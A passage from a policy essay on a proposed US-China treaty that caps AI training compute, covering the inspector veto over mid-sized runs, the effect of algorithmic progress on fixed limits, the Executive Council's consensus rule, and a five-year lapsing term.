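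The draft does include a veto over smaller runs. Any run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Sixteen H100 chips could do 10^22 operations in about a week but would need about two years for 10^24. China could therefore block a modest American project, but it couldn't demand payment for approving a frontier run, because the treaty would ban frontier runs.

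This should make the limit easier for a leader to accept than a veto over frontier training. Congress could write a number into law without giving a Chinese official discretion over American companies. The treaty would also stop China's large training runs and restrict research that improved frontier AI, so the American lead would not disappear as it would if only the leader had to stop. Scher and colleagues still say that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead", and the United States would certainly lose the chance to extend it.

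The effect on the leader depends on how high the limit is. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four proposals with strict limits, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A low limit stops both countries, while a limit just above the leader's present level lets the follower catch up before it binds them equally. Better algorithms would also weaken any fixed limit. If the threefold yearly improvement continued, a run of 10^24 operations would match a present-day run of 10^27 in a little over six years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well, a restriction that would be much harder to defend in an American court.

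The leading power would still need China's consent to resume frontier training, because the treaty's Executive Council decides by consensus. A government that rejects a mutual veto because it fears never being allowed to restart has the same reason to object to this treaty.

Finke's fixed term could remove that objection. A limit that lapsed after five years unless both countries renewed it would stop frontier training without letting China prolong the halt alone. China would get five years in which the gap could not grow through larger training runs. The Trump administration has shown no interest in even a temporary halt, but a fixed term would require it to give up much less than a veto would. It would also provide less safety, since Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but still not be long enough.
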